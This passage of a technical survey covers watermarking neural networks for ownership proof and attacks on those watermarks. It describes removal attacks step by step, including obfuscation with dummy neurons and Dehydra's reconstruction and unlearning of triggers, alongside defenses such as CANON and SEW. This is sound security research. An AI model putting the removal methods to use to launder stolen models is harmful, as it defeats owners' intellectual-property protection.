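| ResNet-18, unrelated | 18% | 42% | 31% | 69% | 41% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 20% | 26% | 14% | 65% | 13% |
| Transformer, noise | 5% | – | 30% | – | 47% |
| Transformer, text | 4% | – | 3% | – | 8% |
| Transformer, unrelated | 28% | – | 88% | – | 97% |
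| Transformer, adversarial | 27% | – | 39% | – | 74% |

A robust neighbourhood around the old weights should not help here, because the new network starts from random weights far from them. On ResNet-18, APP added little except with unrelated pictures. The transformer results are harder to explain. Training on perturbed weights may have made the mark influence the network's answers to ordinary pictures, which the thief then copied. Some of the score could also be chance, because an unmarked transformer might classify many house numbers as "airplane".

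Retraining on the original clean data can revive a mark after fine-tuning. This worked most reliably for marks that used unrelated pictures and least reliably for those that used text. It did not revive the mark in an extracted network, probably because that network's weights were never close to the owner's. The owner could use a revived mark as evidence only if the suspect's service allowed retraining or a third party had access to the weights.

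### A message in every weight

Owners who expect to be able to inspect a suspect model's weights can write a message directly into the weights of their own model. *TATTOOED* (Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022) does this with a technique from mobile phone networks that lets many phones transmit on the same frequency at once. Each phone multiplies its signal by its own long random code, and the base station uses that code to separate the signal from the others.

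TATTOOED treats each bit of the message as a phone and the weights as the shared frequency. The owner has P bits, written as +1 or −1, and chooses R weights to carry them. A secret key generates a random code cᵢ for each bit, a list of R entries that are each +1 or −1. With W₀ for the original weights, the marked weights are

W = W₀ + γ(b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + b_P c_P),

where γ sets the strength. Every bit therefore changes every chosen weight. To read bit i from a suspect network W′, the owner subtracts the original weights, multiplies by the code and adds up:

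yᵢ = Σₖ cᵢₖ(W′ₖ − W₀ₖ).

If yᵢ is positive, the bit is read as +1. At each weight, the bit's code is multiplied by itself, and since (+1)² = (−1)² = 1, the bit's contributions add up to γRbᵢ. The other bits contribute terms with random signs that mostly cancel, leaving a disturbance of about γ√(R(P − 1)).

The scheme adds a second layer of redundancy before spreading the bits. It doubles the length of the message with a low-density parity-check code, a type of error-correcting code. The extra bits record whether certain groups of bits add up to an even or odd number, which helps the decoder find and fix errors. The owner also adds 200 known bits to measure how noisy the reading is, so the 152-bit text used in the tests becomes 504 bits.

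With ten million carrier weights, each bit's signal is about 140 times as strong as the disturbance from the other 503 bits. If a thief zeroes 99% of the weights at random, 100,000 still carry the bit in their original positions, and the signal is still about 14 times as strong as the disturbance, though the zeroed weights also add some noise. If the thief adds random noise instead, about one bit in six comes out wrong once the noise is about 140 times as large as the mark's effect on a typical weight.

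In tests on VGG-16 and CIFAR-10, pruning had these effects:

| Weights set to zero | Clean accuracy | Message bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84.3% | 100% |
| 50% | 80.7% | 100% |
| 75% | 10.0% | 100% |
| 99% | 10.0% | 100% |
| 99.75% | 10.0% | 90.3% |

The message survived changes to 99% of the weights, but the network's accuracy had already fallen to chance when 75% were changed. The whole message also survived 50% pruning, which is more relevant to an owner because the thief still had a usable network at that point. Fine-tuning is a more realistic threat, and the message stayed intact through 1,000 passes over a new dataset as large as the original. It also survived REFIT, a set of fine-tuning attacks that had removed four earlier watermarks. The check made no mistakes on 50 marked and 50 unmarked networks.

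Reading the message requires the original weights W₀, which limits its value as evidence. An owner who still has them could usually show copying by comparing the two networks directly. False claims are also possible, because anyone with a copy W can invent a key and message, subtract the resulting pattern from W, and present the difference as the "original". The check will return the invented message perfectly. Pagnotta and colleagues recommend registering the copyright when embedding the mark. A judge would need a dated commitment to the original weights as well as to the key.

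### Dummy neurons

All this repetition assumes that the owner knows which weight is which. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, attack that assumption by adding neurons that have no effect on the network's answers. They use three kinds:

- Zero neurons have only zeros as incoming or outgoing weights, so they pass nothing on. They are easy to spot.
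- Cliques are groups of neurons with the same incoming weights, and therefore the same output, whose outgoing weights cancel. Three such neurons could send their output onward with weights 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7.
- Splits replace one neuron with several copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original. A neuron with an outgoing weight of 0.6 becomes two, with weights 0.9 and −0.3.

The thief then hides the additions. In common types of network, the thief can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the network's output. Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the output unchanged if the next layer's weights follow the same order. The thief can also enlarge the small grids of weights in convolutional layers by padding them. None of this requires data, training or knowledge of the watermark.

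Yan and colleagues added extra neurons to networks marked by nine schemes, which store marks in the weights, in internal activations or in secret "passport" layers. Clean accuracy stayed exactly the same in every classifier. The ownership check could not run for most schemes because the layers no longer had the expected size, so the researchers trimmed each layer back to size by removing the neurons with the smallest weights. In most cases the message was still unreadable after trimming, even when the attack had added less than 5% extra neurons. With 50% extra neurons, one passport scheme returned gibberish instead of "this is my signature", with 51% of the bits wrong. A scheme that stores a QR code in the pattern of pruned weights failed with 1% extra neurons but held up much better once the layers had been trimmed.

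Dummy neurons do not change the network's outputs, so they cannot affect a trigger set that the owner checks through queries. An owner with both a watermark in the weights and a trigger set could still use the trigger set.

### Why repetition cannot replace lost positions

Repeating a message can protect it against pruning, but not against a thorough shuffle. If a share q of the carrier weights keep their values and positions, each bit keeps a signal of γqR, so a larger R can make up for the weights lost to pruning. After a thorough shuffle, almost no weight is still matched with its own code entry, so q is close to zero. The owner then multiplies each weight by an unrelated +1 or −1, and the sum is as likely to be positive as negative. Adding more carriers does not help, because the shuffle moves them too.

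Adding even one weight early in the list can disrupt watermark extraction because it shifts every later weight by one position. In Uchida and colleagues' scheme, each shifted weight is then multiplied by the wrong column of the secret matrix. Yao and colleagues' hashed watermark, which uses a key to choose its positions, also depends on the order of the weights.

Error correction fails for a related reason. A code that doubles the length of a message can fix at most about 11% of bits flipped at random, however long the message is. When the positions are lost, about 50% of the bits are wrong, so they contain no information about the message and no code, however long, can recover it. The owner has to restore the positions before reading the mark.

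### Restoring the order

Yan and colleagues tried to repair the network themselves. Starting from the first layer, they merged neurons whose incoming weights were multiples of one another, added up their outgoing weights, and deleted any neuron left with no effect. This removed all the dummy neurons, but the messages of all nine schemes remained unreadable because the thief had also rescaled the weights. An owner with the original network could compare it with the repaired one, recover the order and scale of the neurons, and read the mark.

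TATTOOED was not one of the nine schemes, but it may be easier to repair than they are because it already requires the original network. Pagnotta and colleagues undo shuffling by comparing the incoming weights of each neuron in the suspect network with those of each neuron in the original. They work layer by layer and use cosine similarity, which positive rescaling does not change. Split neurons should still match their source because they keep its incoming weights, but the owner would have to merge them before reading the watermark.

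Two later schemes handle reordering differently. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) stores the mark in certain frequency components of a network's filters. These components stay stable during training and move with the filters when a thief reorders them. In AlexNet classifiers for four datasets, the scheme detected the mark every time after random reordering. *MeMark* (2026) watermarks spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, and matches neurons by how they respond to inputs. After reordering combined with fine-tuning or 90% pruning, at most 3.1% of the recovered bits were wrong. However, after a change to the network's width that left its answers unchanged, direct reading got 56% of the bits wrong.

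*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents CANON, the most direct defense against dummy neurons. CANON feeds sample inputs through the suspect network and looks for neurons that never respond or whose responses are always proportional to each other. It then merges or removes them and adjusts every later layer that used their output. Adjusting all of these layers matters in modern networks, where one layer's output may feed several branches that join again later. If CANON adjusted only one branch, the others would no longer match the changed layer.

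Jiang and colleagues report 100% recovery against combinations of all three kinds of dummy neuron, with no loss of accuracy and without using the original network for the repair. However, their test for recovery compares the repaired network with the original and allows neurons to differ in order and scale. Many older schemes require the original order and scale, so their owners may still need the original network to read the message. CANON also does not carry its changes through attention layers, which limits its use on transformers.

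It also relies on the thief's edits leaving the network's function unchanged, because this makes the copies exactly proportional. Fine-tuning the network after adding split neurons would make the copies less exactly proportional, but the thief would again need data and some training.

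## What does redundancy cost in accuracy?

Most triggers carry a label that contradicts their content, so the network has to learn them as exceptions. A classifier divides the space of possible pictures into one region per class, separated by decision boundaries. Each of these triggers bends a boundary around a picture that would otherwise fall in another class's region. Altered copies bend it further, because tilted and blurred versions of the trigger also have to end up in the "truck" region. Clean accuracy falls by the share of ordinary pictures that these bends put in the wrong class.

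### Small exceptions and large ones

Suppose every picture is a point on a flat map. Cats fill a square with sides of length 10, trucks fill a neighbouring square of the same size, and half of all pictures show cats. The owner places triggers among the cats and labels them "truck", and the network turns a disc around each one into truck territory. If the discs do not overlap, the cost is:

| Triggers | Radius of each disc | Cats mislabelled | All pictures mislabelled |
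|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 1 | 31% | 16% |

Using ten times as many triggers reduces accuracy ten times as much, while making the disc around each trigger ten times as wide reduces it a hundred times as much. Watermark augmentation widens the region around each trigger, so it risks this larger loss.

Real pictures are spread very unevenly across the space of possible pictures, so a trigger can be placed where there are hardly any. Suppose the triggers lie one unit above the cats' square, because ordinary cat pictures do not contain a pure white square. Discs with a radius of up to 1 then do not reduce accuracy. At a radius of 1.5, each disc overlaps the cats' square and covers about 0.8% of the cats. A watermark can therefore tolerate some distortion without reducing accuracy, but only up to a point. For example, a heavily blurred white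 square looks much like a patch of snow, which an ordinary cat picture can contain.

Triggers with the same pattern and label can share a single change to the decision boundary, so a hundred cat images with a white square may require little more change to the network than ten. With abstract images that have assorted labels, the network must learn a separate exception for each one.

### Measured costs of more triggers

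In the ten-trigger experiments by Li, He and colleagues, raising the total number of marked pictures from 100 to 5,000 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over four types of network, by 0.3 points with a shared class, 0.4 with next-class labels and 0.9 with random classes. Part of this loss may be due to the smaller amount of clean training data, since the marked pictures replaced a tenth of the ordinary ones.

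Accuracy sometimes fell more on the 20-class subset of ImageNet. With next-class labels, raising the marked share from 1% to 10% lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.0% to 75.5%, but a vision transformer lost only 0.4 points. The transformer was pretrained on other images, which may have helped it learn the exceptions with less loss of accuracy.

Language models provide a more direct test of whether contradiction causes the loss, because an owner can choose how implausible each secret answer is. For 1,024 pairs in the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues measured these average test scores:

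| Answers to ordinary English questions | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.5 | 55.8 |
| Unusual but sensible | 58.0 | 61.1 |

They also varied how many of the most likely answers they excluded before choosing an answer. The score stayed almost flat until the excluded answers accounted for 90% of the probability, then fell sharply. Questions made of random tokens lowered the score very little, even with random answers, because they are far from ordinary text. These questions resemble the triggers outside the cats' square, but a thief's service can easily recognise and block them.

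The loss also stayed small in Llama models with one and three billion parameters. Even the smallest kept close to half of 8,192 pairs after fine-tuning, and with 1,024 pairs the smaller models kept more than the largest did. Limited capacity therefore does not seem to constrain sets of this size. The result may not carry over to today's most capable models, which are much larger.

### What a fair comparison needs

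To measure how much accuracy is lost to redundancy, an owner can train three versions of the same network: one without a mark, one with the plain mark, and one with the redundant mark. The owner should train all three on the same ordinary data for the same amount of time, then test them on unmodified inputs. Any drop in accuracy from the unmarked network to the plainly marked one is due to watermarking, and any further drop in the redundantly marked network is due to redundancy. If the redundant method also changes training in some other way, such as adding noise to the weights, the owner should make the same change when training the unmarked network.

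Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of about 0.42 points, so an apparent loss of half a point could easily be chance. With ten runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between their averages falls to about 0.13 points.

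Adi and colleagues compared marked networks with an unmarked one but did not include a redundant version. Studies of redundancy usually leave out a different part of the comparison:

| Form of redundancy | Study | Clean accuracy | Retention | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies (patch triggers, CIFAR-10) | Guo and colleagues | 85% to 79%, on distorted pictures | 9% to 100% under PST | Accuracy on untouched pictures |
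| More triggers (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | Nasery, Hayase and colleagues | No significant drop with up to 24,576 pairs | About 790 surviving pairs from 1,024; over 4,900 from 8,192 | Larger models |
| Further watermarks (ten instead of one, CIFAR-10) | Li, He and colleagues | 93.1% to 92.9% | No comparison after removal attacks | An unmarked network |
| Weight perturbation (text triggers, 100-class ImageNet subset) | Gan and colleagues | 74.8% to 72.3% | 20% to 60%, average of six attacks | An unmarked network |

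The networks with ten watermarks lost little accuracy, but they had the same total number of marked pictures as the networks with one, divided among the ten marks. An owner who keeps the first mark at full size and adds nine more could lose more accuracy.

The accuracy lost to weight perturbation depended on the task. On CIFAR-10, Gan and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.1 to 0.4 points relative to the plain mark, too small to distinguish from chance with three runs. On the ImageNet subset, the loss was 1.1 to 3.0 points, even though they searched a smaller neighbourhood of weights to protect clean accuracy. Results on CIFAR-10 may therefore understate the loss on harder tasks.

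### Errors that average accuracy hides

A network can keep a high average score and still become much easier to fool. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reliable Model Watermarking* that memorising wrong labels creates shortcuts, simple cues that lead the network to a wrong answer. An attacker who wants to cause errors can search for such a cue without knowing the owner's triggers.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, and attacked them in two ways. One attack looked for a single change of at most 200 pixels, less than 0.5% of a picture, that would cause errors on as many pictures as possible. The other made a separate change of at most 50 pixels for each picture. The last two columns show how often each attack succeeded:

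| Network | Clean accuracy | One change for all pictures | Separate change for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 98.3% | 2% | 32% |
| Entangled watermarks | 95.9% | 83% | 85% |
| Certified method | 97.2% | 71% | 72% |
| Margin-based watermark | 89.8% | 12% | 39% |
| MEA-Defender | 87.9% | 67% | 80% |

The certified method lowered clean accuracy by about one point but made the single change roughly 30 times as effective. The margin-based watermark, which uses random labels, looks much safer, but it is trained on deceptive versions of its triggers, which protects the network in general. When Zhu and colleagues trained marked and unmarked networks in the same way on ordinary pictures, the marked ones were still easier to fool.

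An attacker can find a harmful pattern without the weights by copying the network through model extraction and searching on the copy. A pattern found on a copy of a MEA-Defender network fooled the original 48% of the time, compared with 16% for a pattern found on an unmarked network. The owner's customers are exposed to this risk even if nobody steals the model.

These tests do not show how much of the danger comes from redundancy, because all four marks were designed to resist removal and none was compared with an ordinary trigger set. The tests also leave out watermark augmentation, which might make a network easier to attack by training it to respond to many distorted versions of a trigger.

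Average accuracy can also hide the loss of an entire class. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues relabelled unaltered pictures from one CIFAR-100 class as another class and trained a network on them after every ordinary batch. In the extreme case, the network mislabelled every picture in the original class. Its average accuracy fell by only about one point because that class makes up 1% of the test pictures. The mark survived model extraction almost perfectly because the thief's ordinary queries included pictures from that class, so the copy learned the same error.

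In two published schemes, similar errors helped the watermark survive extraction. On CIFAR-10, the margin-based network misclassified more than 11% of its training pictures, and MEA-Defender almost 5%. When the researchers removed these pictures from the thief's queries, watermark accuracy after extraction fell from 79% to 53% for the margin-based mark and from 88% to 30% for MEA-Defender. In a study that reports only average accuracy and retention, the retention gained from such errors would look like a success.

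### Teaching unusual correct answers

Zhu and colleagues propose triggers that the network learns to label correctly, as in frontier stitching. Instead of slightly altering existing pictures, they generate new ones that other classifiers get wrong:

1. Give a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, the class the picture should show.
2. Adjust the starting noise so that the finished picture will fool a classifier.
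3. Make further adjustments at each step and to the finished picture, while keeping its class clear to a person.
4. Train the network to give these pictures their true labels.

An unrelated network may also get some of the trigger pictures right. The owner therefore keeps a control set of similar pictures that the marked network gets wrong, and subtracts accuracy on the controls from accuracy on the triggers. Unmarked networks scored between −1% and 0.2% on this measure. A generally better classifier should do well on both sets, so its score should stay low.

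The method also trains the whole network, including on ordinary pictures, to tolerate harmful weight changes and to give answers that a copy can learn from more easily. On Imagenette, clean accuracy was 98.0%, which is within the normal variation of the unmarked network. The single change for all pictures fooled the network 3% of the time, about as often as the unmarked one, and separate changes succeeded 21% of the time instead of 32%. Watermark scores after removal attacks were:

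| Dataset | Pruning and fine-tuning | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97% | 83% |
| Imagenette | 92% | 68% |

The mark was weaker against a thief who fine-tuned the stolen CIFAR-10 network on deceptive pictures, which cut its score to 56%. Still, the results show that a mark can survive several attacks without using the wrong labels that cause most of the loss in accuracy.

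### Triggers made from familiar features

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, keep the wrong labels but build triggers from features the network already needs. They combine two training pictures, perhaps a car and a cat, and assign a third class to the result. One version places the pictures in opposite corners of a larger white canvas. The other blends them into a single picture,

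x = r·x₁ + (1 − r)·x₂,

where r sets how strongly the first picture shows. If the network relies on its ordinary car and cat features to recognise the trigger, a thief should find it hard to erase the mark without damaging those features.

They also switch off a random selection of weights at each training step. The remaining weights have to produce the chosen label without them, which spreads the mark through the network. With blended triggers and r = 0.5, clean accuracy did not fall on any of the four datasets:

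| Dataset | Unmarked | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 73.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 66.0% | 69.5% |

Wen and colleagues attribute the gains to switching off weights, a technique that can improve a network's performance on new pictures. The published baseline is an unmarked network trained without this technique, so the technique's benefit may hide a loss of accuracy caused by the mark.

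On CIFAR-10, watermark accuracy stayed at 100% after ten rounds of fine-tuning, each with 20 passes over the data, while with older schemes it was between 43% and 96%. It also stayed at 100% after pruning 80% of the weights. When the thief retrained the network for a different task, 87% of the blended triggers still worked. Part of this strength comes from switching off weights, which raised watermark accuracy after fine-tuning by about ten points on average and by more than 20 on CIFAR-100.

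A thief could also try to block the triggers. A detector trained on imitation triggers caught almost every picture with white corners. It caught 77% of the blended ones, but also flagged 44% of ordinary pictures, far too many for a working service to refuse.

A blend of a car and a cat is still labeled as something else, so the label contradicts the features even when they are familiar. MEA-Defender also makes its triggers by combining pictures from two classes, and small changes to inputs fooled its watermarked networks far more often than unmarked networks. Function-coupled watermarks may have the same weakness, but Wen and colleagues did not test them against adversarial inputs.

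## Can an attacker rebuild the triggers and remove them together?

An attacker who fine-tunes or prunes a stolen network without knowing the triggers hopes to damage the watermark before damaging anything useful. Extra marks make this harder. But a network that recognises its triggers must contain information about them, and an attacker who has the weights can try to extract it, generate inputs that resemble the triggers, and train the network to forget them all at once. Extra marks give this attacker more to remove, but may also make the watermark easier to find.

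Early attacks of this kind looked for a single pattern. The attack in *Detect and remove watermark in deep neural networks via generative adversarial networks* (2021) needs at most 10% of the training data, but its success depends on how closely the rebuilt pattern resembles the real one. A set of abstract pictures with assorted labels has no common pattern to rebuild. Lu and colleagues designed Dehydra to work on such sets too, even when the attacker doesn't know which scheme the owner used.

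### Rebuilding inputs for every class

Dehydra relies on the network having memorised its triggers unusually well. For a classifier with ten classes, it works as follows:

1. For each class, start with 250 random images and adjust their pixels until the network assigns them to that class.
2. While doing so, keep the images smooth and push the signals they produce inside the network towards averages stored during training.
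3. Check whether the network's answers for one class are unusually steady under noise. If so, treat that class as the mark's only chosen label and discard the images for the other classes.
4. Split each remaining batch into a half that resembles ordinary pictures and a half that resembles triggers.
5. Fine-tune the network for ten passes to give the trigger-like images different labels, while preserving its answers to ordinary pictures.

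The stored averages come from batch normalisation. During training, each normalisation layer l keeps a running mean μ_l and variance σ_l² of the signals that pass through it. For a batch B of rebuilt images, Dehydra adds the penalty

Σ_l ( ‖μ_l(B) − μ_l‖² + ‖σ_l²(B) − σ_l²‖² ).

Owners usually show the network its triggers far more often than ordinary pictures, so the triggers influence these averages disproportionately. Matching the averages therefore makes the images more like the triggers. Dehydra leaves out the last two normalisation layers so that the search can explore more of each class.

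Some of the images rebuilt for entangled watermarks contained white patches like those on the real triggers, while those rebuilt for Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures contained coloured fringes. The same unlearning step removed neither mark when Lu and colleagues instead used an adapted version of Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern.

The split in step 4 limits the damage to clean accuracy. Images rebuilt for the class "truck" contain features of real trucks, which the thief wants the network to keep recognizing. Dehydra finds the neurons that respond most consistently to the whole batch. Real trucks usually activate these neurons more than the triggers do, so Dehydra puts the images that activate them most into the ordinary half. If the mark has a single chosen label, the thief can use this half in place of real pictures and needs no data.

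### Finding the marked class

Step 3 uses a side effect of fixed-class watermarks. If every trigger is labelled "truck", the network learns from a wider variety of inputs for that class and sees them more often. Its "truck" answers should then be less sensitive to small changes in either the picture or the weights. Lu and colleagues call this smoothness and measure it for each class c as

S(c) = average over the rebuilt images x of Pr[ f(x + ε₁; θ + ε₂) = c ],

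where ε₁ and ε₂ are random noise added to the picture and to the weights θ. If the steadiest class leads the next by more than 0.4 on CIFAR-10, Dehydra concludes that the mark is fixed-class.

They prove a version of this for a simple linear classifier with two classes of equal size, each forming a round cloud of points. The owner adds triggers to one class and shows them p times as often as all the ordinary data together. The network therefore sees that class 1 + 2p times as often as the other. If s is the ratio of the marked class's spread to the other's, the marked class is smoother whenever

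1 < s < 1 + 2p.

With p = 0.25, for example, this holds if the triggers widen the class by less than 50%. Varied triggers raise s above 1, and frequent repetition raises the upper limit. Watermark augmentation raises both, because the network sees each trigger in many versions alongside the original. The proof does not cover deep networks, and none of the ten marks that Lu and colleagues attacked was augmented, but their measurements on real networks showed the same difference. In ten trials per scheme, with new triggers and labels each time, the true class of a fixed-class mark was always the steadiest.

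Dehydra can fail if it wrongly treats a mark as fixed-class. When the researchers forced it to do this with two non-fixed-class marks on CIFAR-10, both survived almost intact. Treating a fixed-class mark as non-fixed-class still removed the mark and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. The attack therefore assumes a fixed class only when the lead is large.

### Ten marks on three datasets

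Lu and colleagues count a mark as removed if watermark accuracy falls below the decision threshold and the network keeps at least 90% of its original clean accuracy. They set each threshold τ using 20 unmarked networks, then rescale watermark accuracy W so that the threshold is always 50 and a perfect score is 100:

score = 50 · (1 + (W − τ)/(1 − τ)), or zero if this is negative.

A score of 45 can therefore mean that no triggers work. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, where the thief had 1,000 labelled pictures, or 2% of the training set. The last column converts the scores back into ordinary watermark accuracy.

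| Mark | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Score after | Watermark accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One chosen label* | | | | |
| Text on pictures ("Content") | 93.8% | 93.1% | 45.8 | 3% |
| Noise on pictures | 94.1% | 93.1% | 5.7 | 0% |
| Unrelated pictures | 93.7% | 92.7% | 44.9 | 0% |
| Null embedding | 93.3% | 91.4% | 41.5 | 6% |
| Entangled watermark ("EWE") | 94.0% | 93.3% | 47.6 | 0% |
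| *Assorted labels* | | | | |
| Abstract pictures (Adi) | 93.9% | 86.0% | 49.3 | 13% |
| Frontier stitching | 93.0% | 88.1% | 44.3 | 12% |
| Exponential weighting | 92.9% | 88.2% | 46.3 | 7% |
| Hidden logo | 91.2% | 90.1% | 46.2 | 8% |
| Signature in pixels | 94.0% | 88.5% | 47.2 | 9% |

With labelled pictures, Dehydra brought every mark below its threshold. Laundering, an older reconstruction attack, removed only the text mark in the same test. Removing marks with assorted labels reduced accuracy more, and the attacks on the abstract pictures and the pixel signature would not count as successes under Lukas and colleagues' limit of five points. With 2,000 unlabelled pictures from CIFAR-100 instead of labelled ones, Dehydra removed nine marks and left the abstract pictures above the threshold. Without data, it removed all five fixed-class marks and lowered clean accuracy by at most 5.5 points.

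According to the paper's abstract, Dehydra erases all ten marks, but the results on the other datasets are weaker. On CIFAR-100, with 1,000 labelled pictures, only the scores for text, null embedding and the entangled watermark fell below 50. All five marks with assorted labels survived, with 14% to 22% of their triggers still working. Unmarked networks with a hundred classes rarely give the assigned labels for that many triggers, so the owner would have a strong case. The attack also cut the clean accuracy of the network marked with abstract pictures from 75.6% to 64.8%. One likely reason for the weaker results is that 100 triggers spread over 100 classes add only about one picture to each class, which leaves little trace.

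On MNIST, six marks fell below their thresholds. The other four kept only 3% to 8% of their triggers, but this was still above their thresholds, which were below 1%. The network used for MNIST had no normalisation layers, so Dehydra can work without the averages those layers store, at least on a simple task.

### Does a larger mark help the owner or the thief?

The null-embedding mark had 500 triggers, five times as many as most of the other marks. Dehydra removed it by making the model unlearn 125 rebuilt images. Lu and colleagues infer that the attack repairs the neurons behind the response and does not just erase individual examples. All 500 triggers used the same pattern and label, so the attacker had only one rule to remove.

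They also tested whether much larger trigger sets would resist the attack. More triggers should disrupt the split in step 4, which assumes that ordinary pictures make up most of each class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, so an owner with 5,000 triggers for one label trains the network on as many different triggers as ordinary pictures of that class.

| Triggers | Text: clean accuracy before attack | Text: score after | Entangled: clean accuracy before attack | Entangled: score after |
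|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.8% | 45.8 | 94.0% | 47.6 |
| 1,000 | 91.9% | 52.0 | 90.3% | 62.3 |
| 2,000 | 91.8% | 53.1 | 90.0% | 74.9 |
| 5,000 | 88.5% | 58.1 | 89.4% | 79.6 |

With 1,000 triggers, both marks already stayed above the removal line. If the thresholds did not change with the size of the set, the share of triggers that still worked rose from 3% of the original 100 to about 25% of 5,000 for the text mark, and from none to 61% for the entangled mark. In most earlier experiments, a larger set made each trigger easier to erase. Here a larger share survived, although the owner's model lost about five points of clean accuracy.

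Lu and colleagues reply that a thief with some ordinary pictures can skip the split and restore the attack's strength. They report no test of this on the enlarged sets. In an experiment with smaller sets, the attack without the split still removed all four marks they tried and reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points. This makes the reply plausible, but a mark that supplies half of a class's training examples is a much harder case.

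These results do not settle whether redundancy helps the thief. The theory suggests that varied, repeated triggers make a marked class easier to detect, while the experiment shows that a very large set is harder to remove once the thief has found it. Easier detection may not help the thief much if the thief could find the class anyway, as happened with sets of ordinary size.

### Decoy triggers

An owner can also try to mislead the detection step. Lu and colleagues took 100 triggers with assorted labels and added decoys that all shared one label. They hoped that Dehydra would misclassify the mark as fixed-class, unlearn the decoys' class, and miss the real triggers. They tried this with two marks, including Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures.

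With 100 decoys, the lead of the steadiest class stayed near 0.1, and the scores after the attack were 60 and 52. With 150, the decoys worked for one mark but not the other. With 200, the lead passed 0.5 in both networks, and the scores were 96 and 98. The decoys lowered clean accuracy by about three points on average.

A thief who expects decoys can skip the detection step and always treat the mark as non-fixed-class. The earlier tests of detection errors suggest that this would do little harm on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered clean accuracy by another seven points for the text mark and five for null embedding. Decoys might therefore make removal more damaging to accuracy on harder tasks, but nobody in this study attacked a decoyed network with detection switched off.

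The researchers also tried differentially private training, whose added noise scattered the information Dehydra uses. This helped protect the text mark, but few owners would accept the loss of accuracy. With the strongest privacy setting, the mark was fully intact after the attack, but the network's clean accuracy was only 57% even before the attack. With the weakest setting, clean accuracy was 80% and the mark's score after the attack was 83.

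### Training the network to ignore near misses

Dehydra needs only inputs that activate the same response as the exact triggers. Qiu and colleagues therefore try to eliminate these approximate triggers with specificity-enhanced watermarking (SEW), which trains the network to respond to the owner's triggers but not to slightly altered versions.

They measure specificity by how much random noise a trigger can tolerate. Starting with no noise, the procedure repeatedly updates the noise level σ:

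σ ← σ + (η/n) · Σᵢ [ P(yᵢ | xᵢ + ε) − max over j ≠ yᵢ of P(j | xᵢ + ε) ].

Here ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, P is the probability the network assigns to a label, and η sets the step size. While the chosen label yᵢ is much more likely than any other label, σ grows quickly. It stops growing when yᵢ and the most likely other label are equally likely on average. The final σ is the specificity score. A lower score means a more specific mark, because less noise is enough to disable the trigger.

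To lower the score, the owner adds "cover" pictures to the training data. Each carries a noisy version of the trigger pattern but keeps its true label tᵢ. With λ to adjust the strength of the noise, the owner minimises

Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ℓ(f(xᵢ + λε), tᵢ) ].

A cat picture with a clean white square is labelled "truck", while one with a noisy square is labelled "cat". If the noise is too weak, the network sees almost identical pictures with contradictory labels. With the noise strength σ fixed at 0.01, only 53% of the triggers worked before any attack. If the noise is too strong, the network learns to ignore only patterns it would have ignored anyway. SEW therefore adjusts σ every 100 training steps to match the noise that ordinary pictures can tolerate.

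In the main test, the owner put a random six-by-six-pixel patch on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, gave them all the same label, and added 100 cover pictures. This lowered the patch's noise tolerance from 0.357 to 0.036. Qiu and colleagues point out that the noisy patches within this tolerance fill a volume in 108 dimensions, one for each colour value. Reducing the radius about tenfold shrinks that volume by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁷. This factor overstates the protection, because Dehydra follows the network's gradients towards inputs that work instead of searching the space at random.

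After Dehydra, the network trained with the cover pictures still recognised 98.67% of its triggers, compared with 2.67% for the same patch without the cover pictures. Clean accuracy was 92.8% with the cover pictures and 93.0% without them before the attack, and about 92% in both cases afterwards. The cover pictures also improved watermark accuracy after Dehydra on harder tasks, from 15% to 91% on CIFAR-100 and from 30% to 99% on Tiny-ImageNet.

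Two other reconstruction attacks, MOTH and FeatureRE, left about 98% of the triggers working on CIFAR-10, compared with 8% when the cover pictures were left out. FeatureRE is a weak test on its own, since six of the ten older marks also kept more than 85% of their triggers against it. Fine-tuning and pruning weakened the SEW mark only at settings that also ruined clean accuracy.

### Is specificity the whole explanation?

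The comparison with and without cover pictures is good evidence, because the patch, labels and network were the same. The comparison with other marks is less tidy. Qiu and colleagues measured the noise tolerance of ten older schemes on CIFAR-10 and then attacked them with Dehydra:

| Mark | Noise tolerance | Watermark accuracy after Dehydra |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled watermark | 0.386 | 5% |
| Noise on pictures | 0.368 | 4% |
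| Text on pictures | 0.351 | 4% |
| Unrelated pictures | 0.270 | 5% |
| Frontier stitching | 0.224 | 9% |
| Exponential weighting | 0.114 | 89% |
| Margin-based watermark | 0.106 | 23% |
| Abstract pictures (Adi) | 0.066 | 15% |
| Signature in pixels | 0.047 | 93% |
| Picture-specific faint patterns | 0.037 | 4% |
| Random patch with SEW | 0.036 | 99% |

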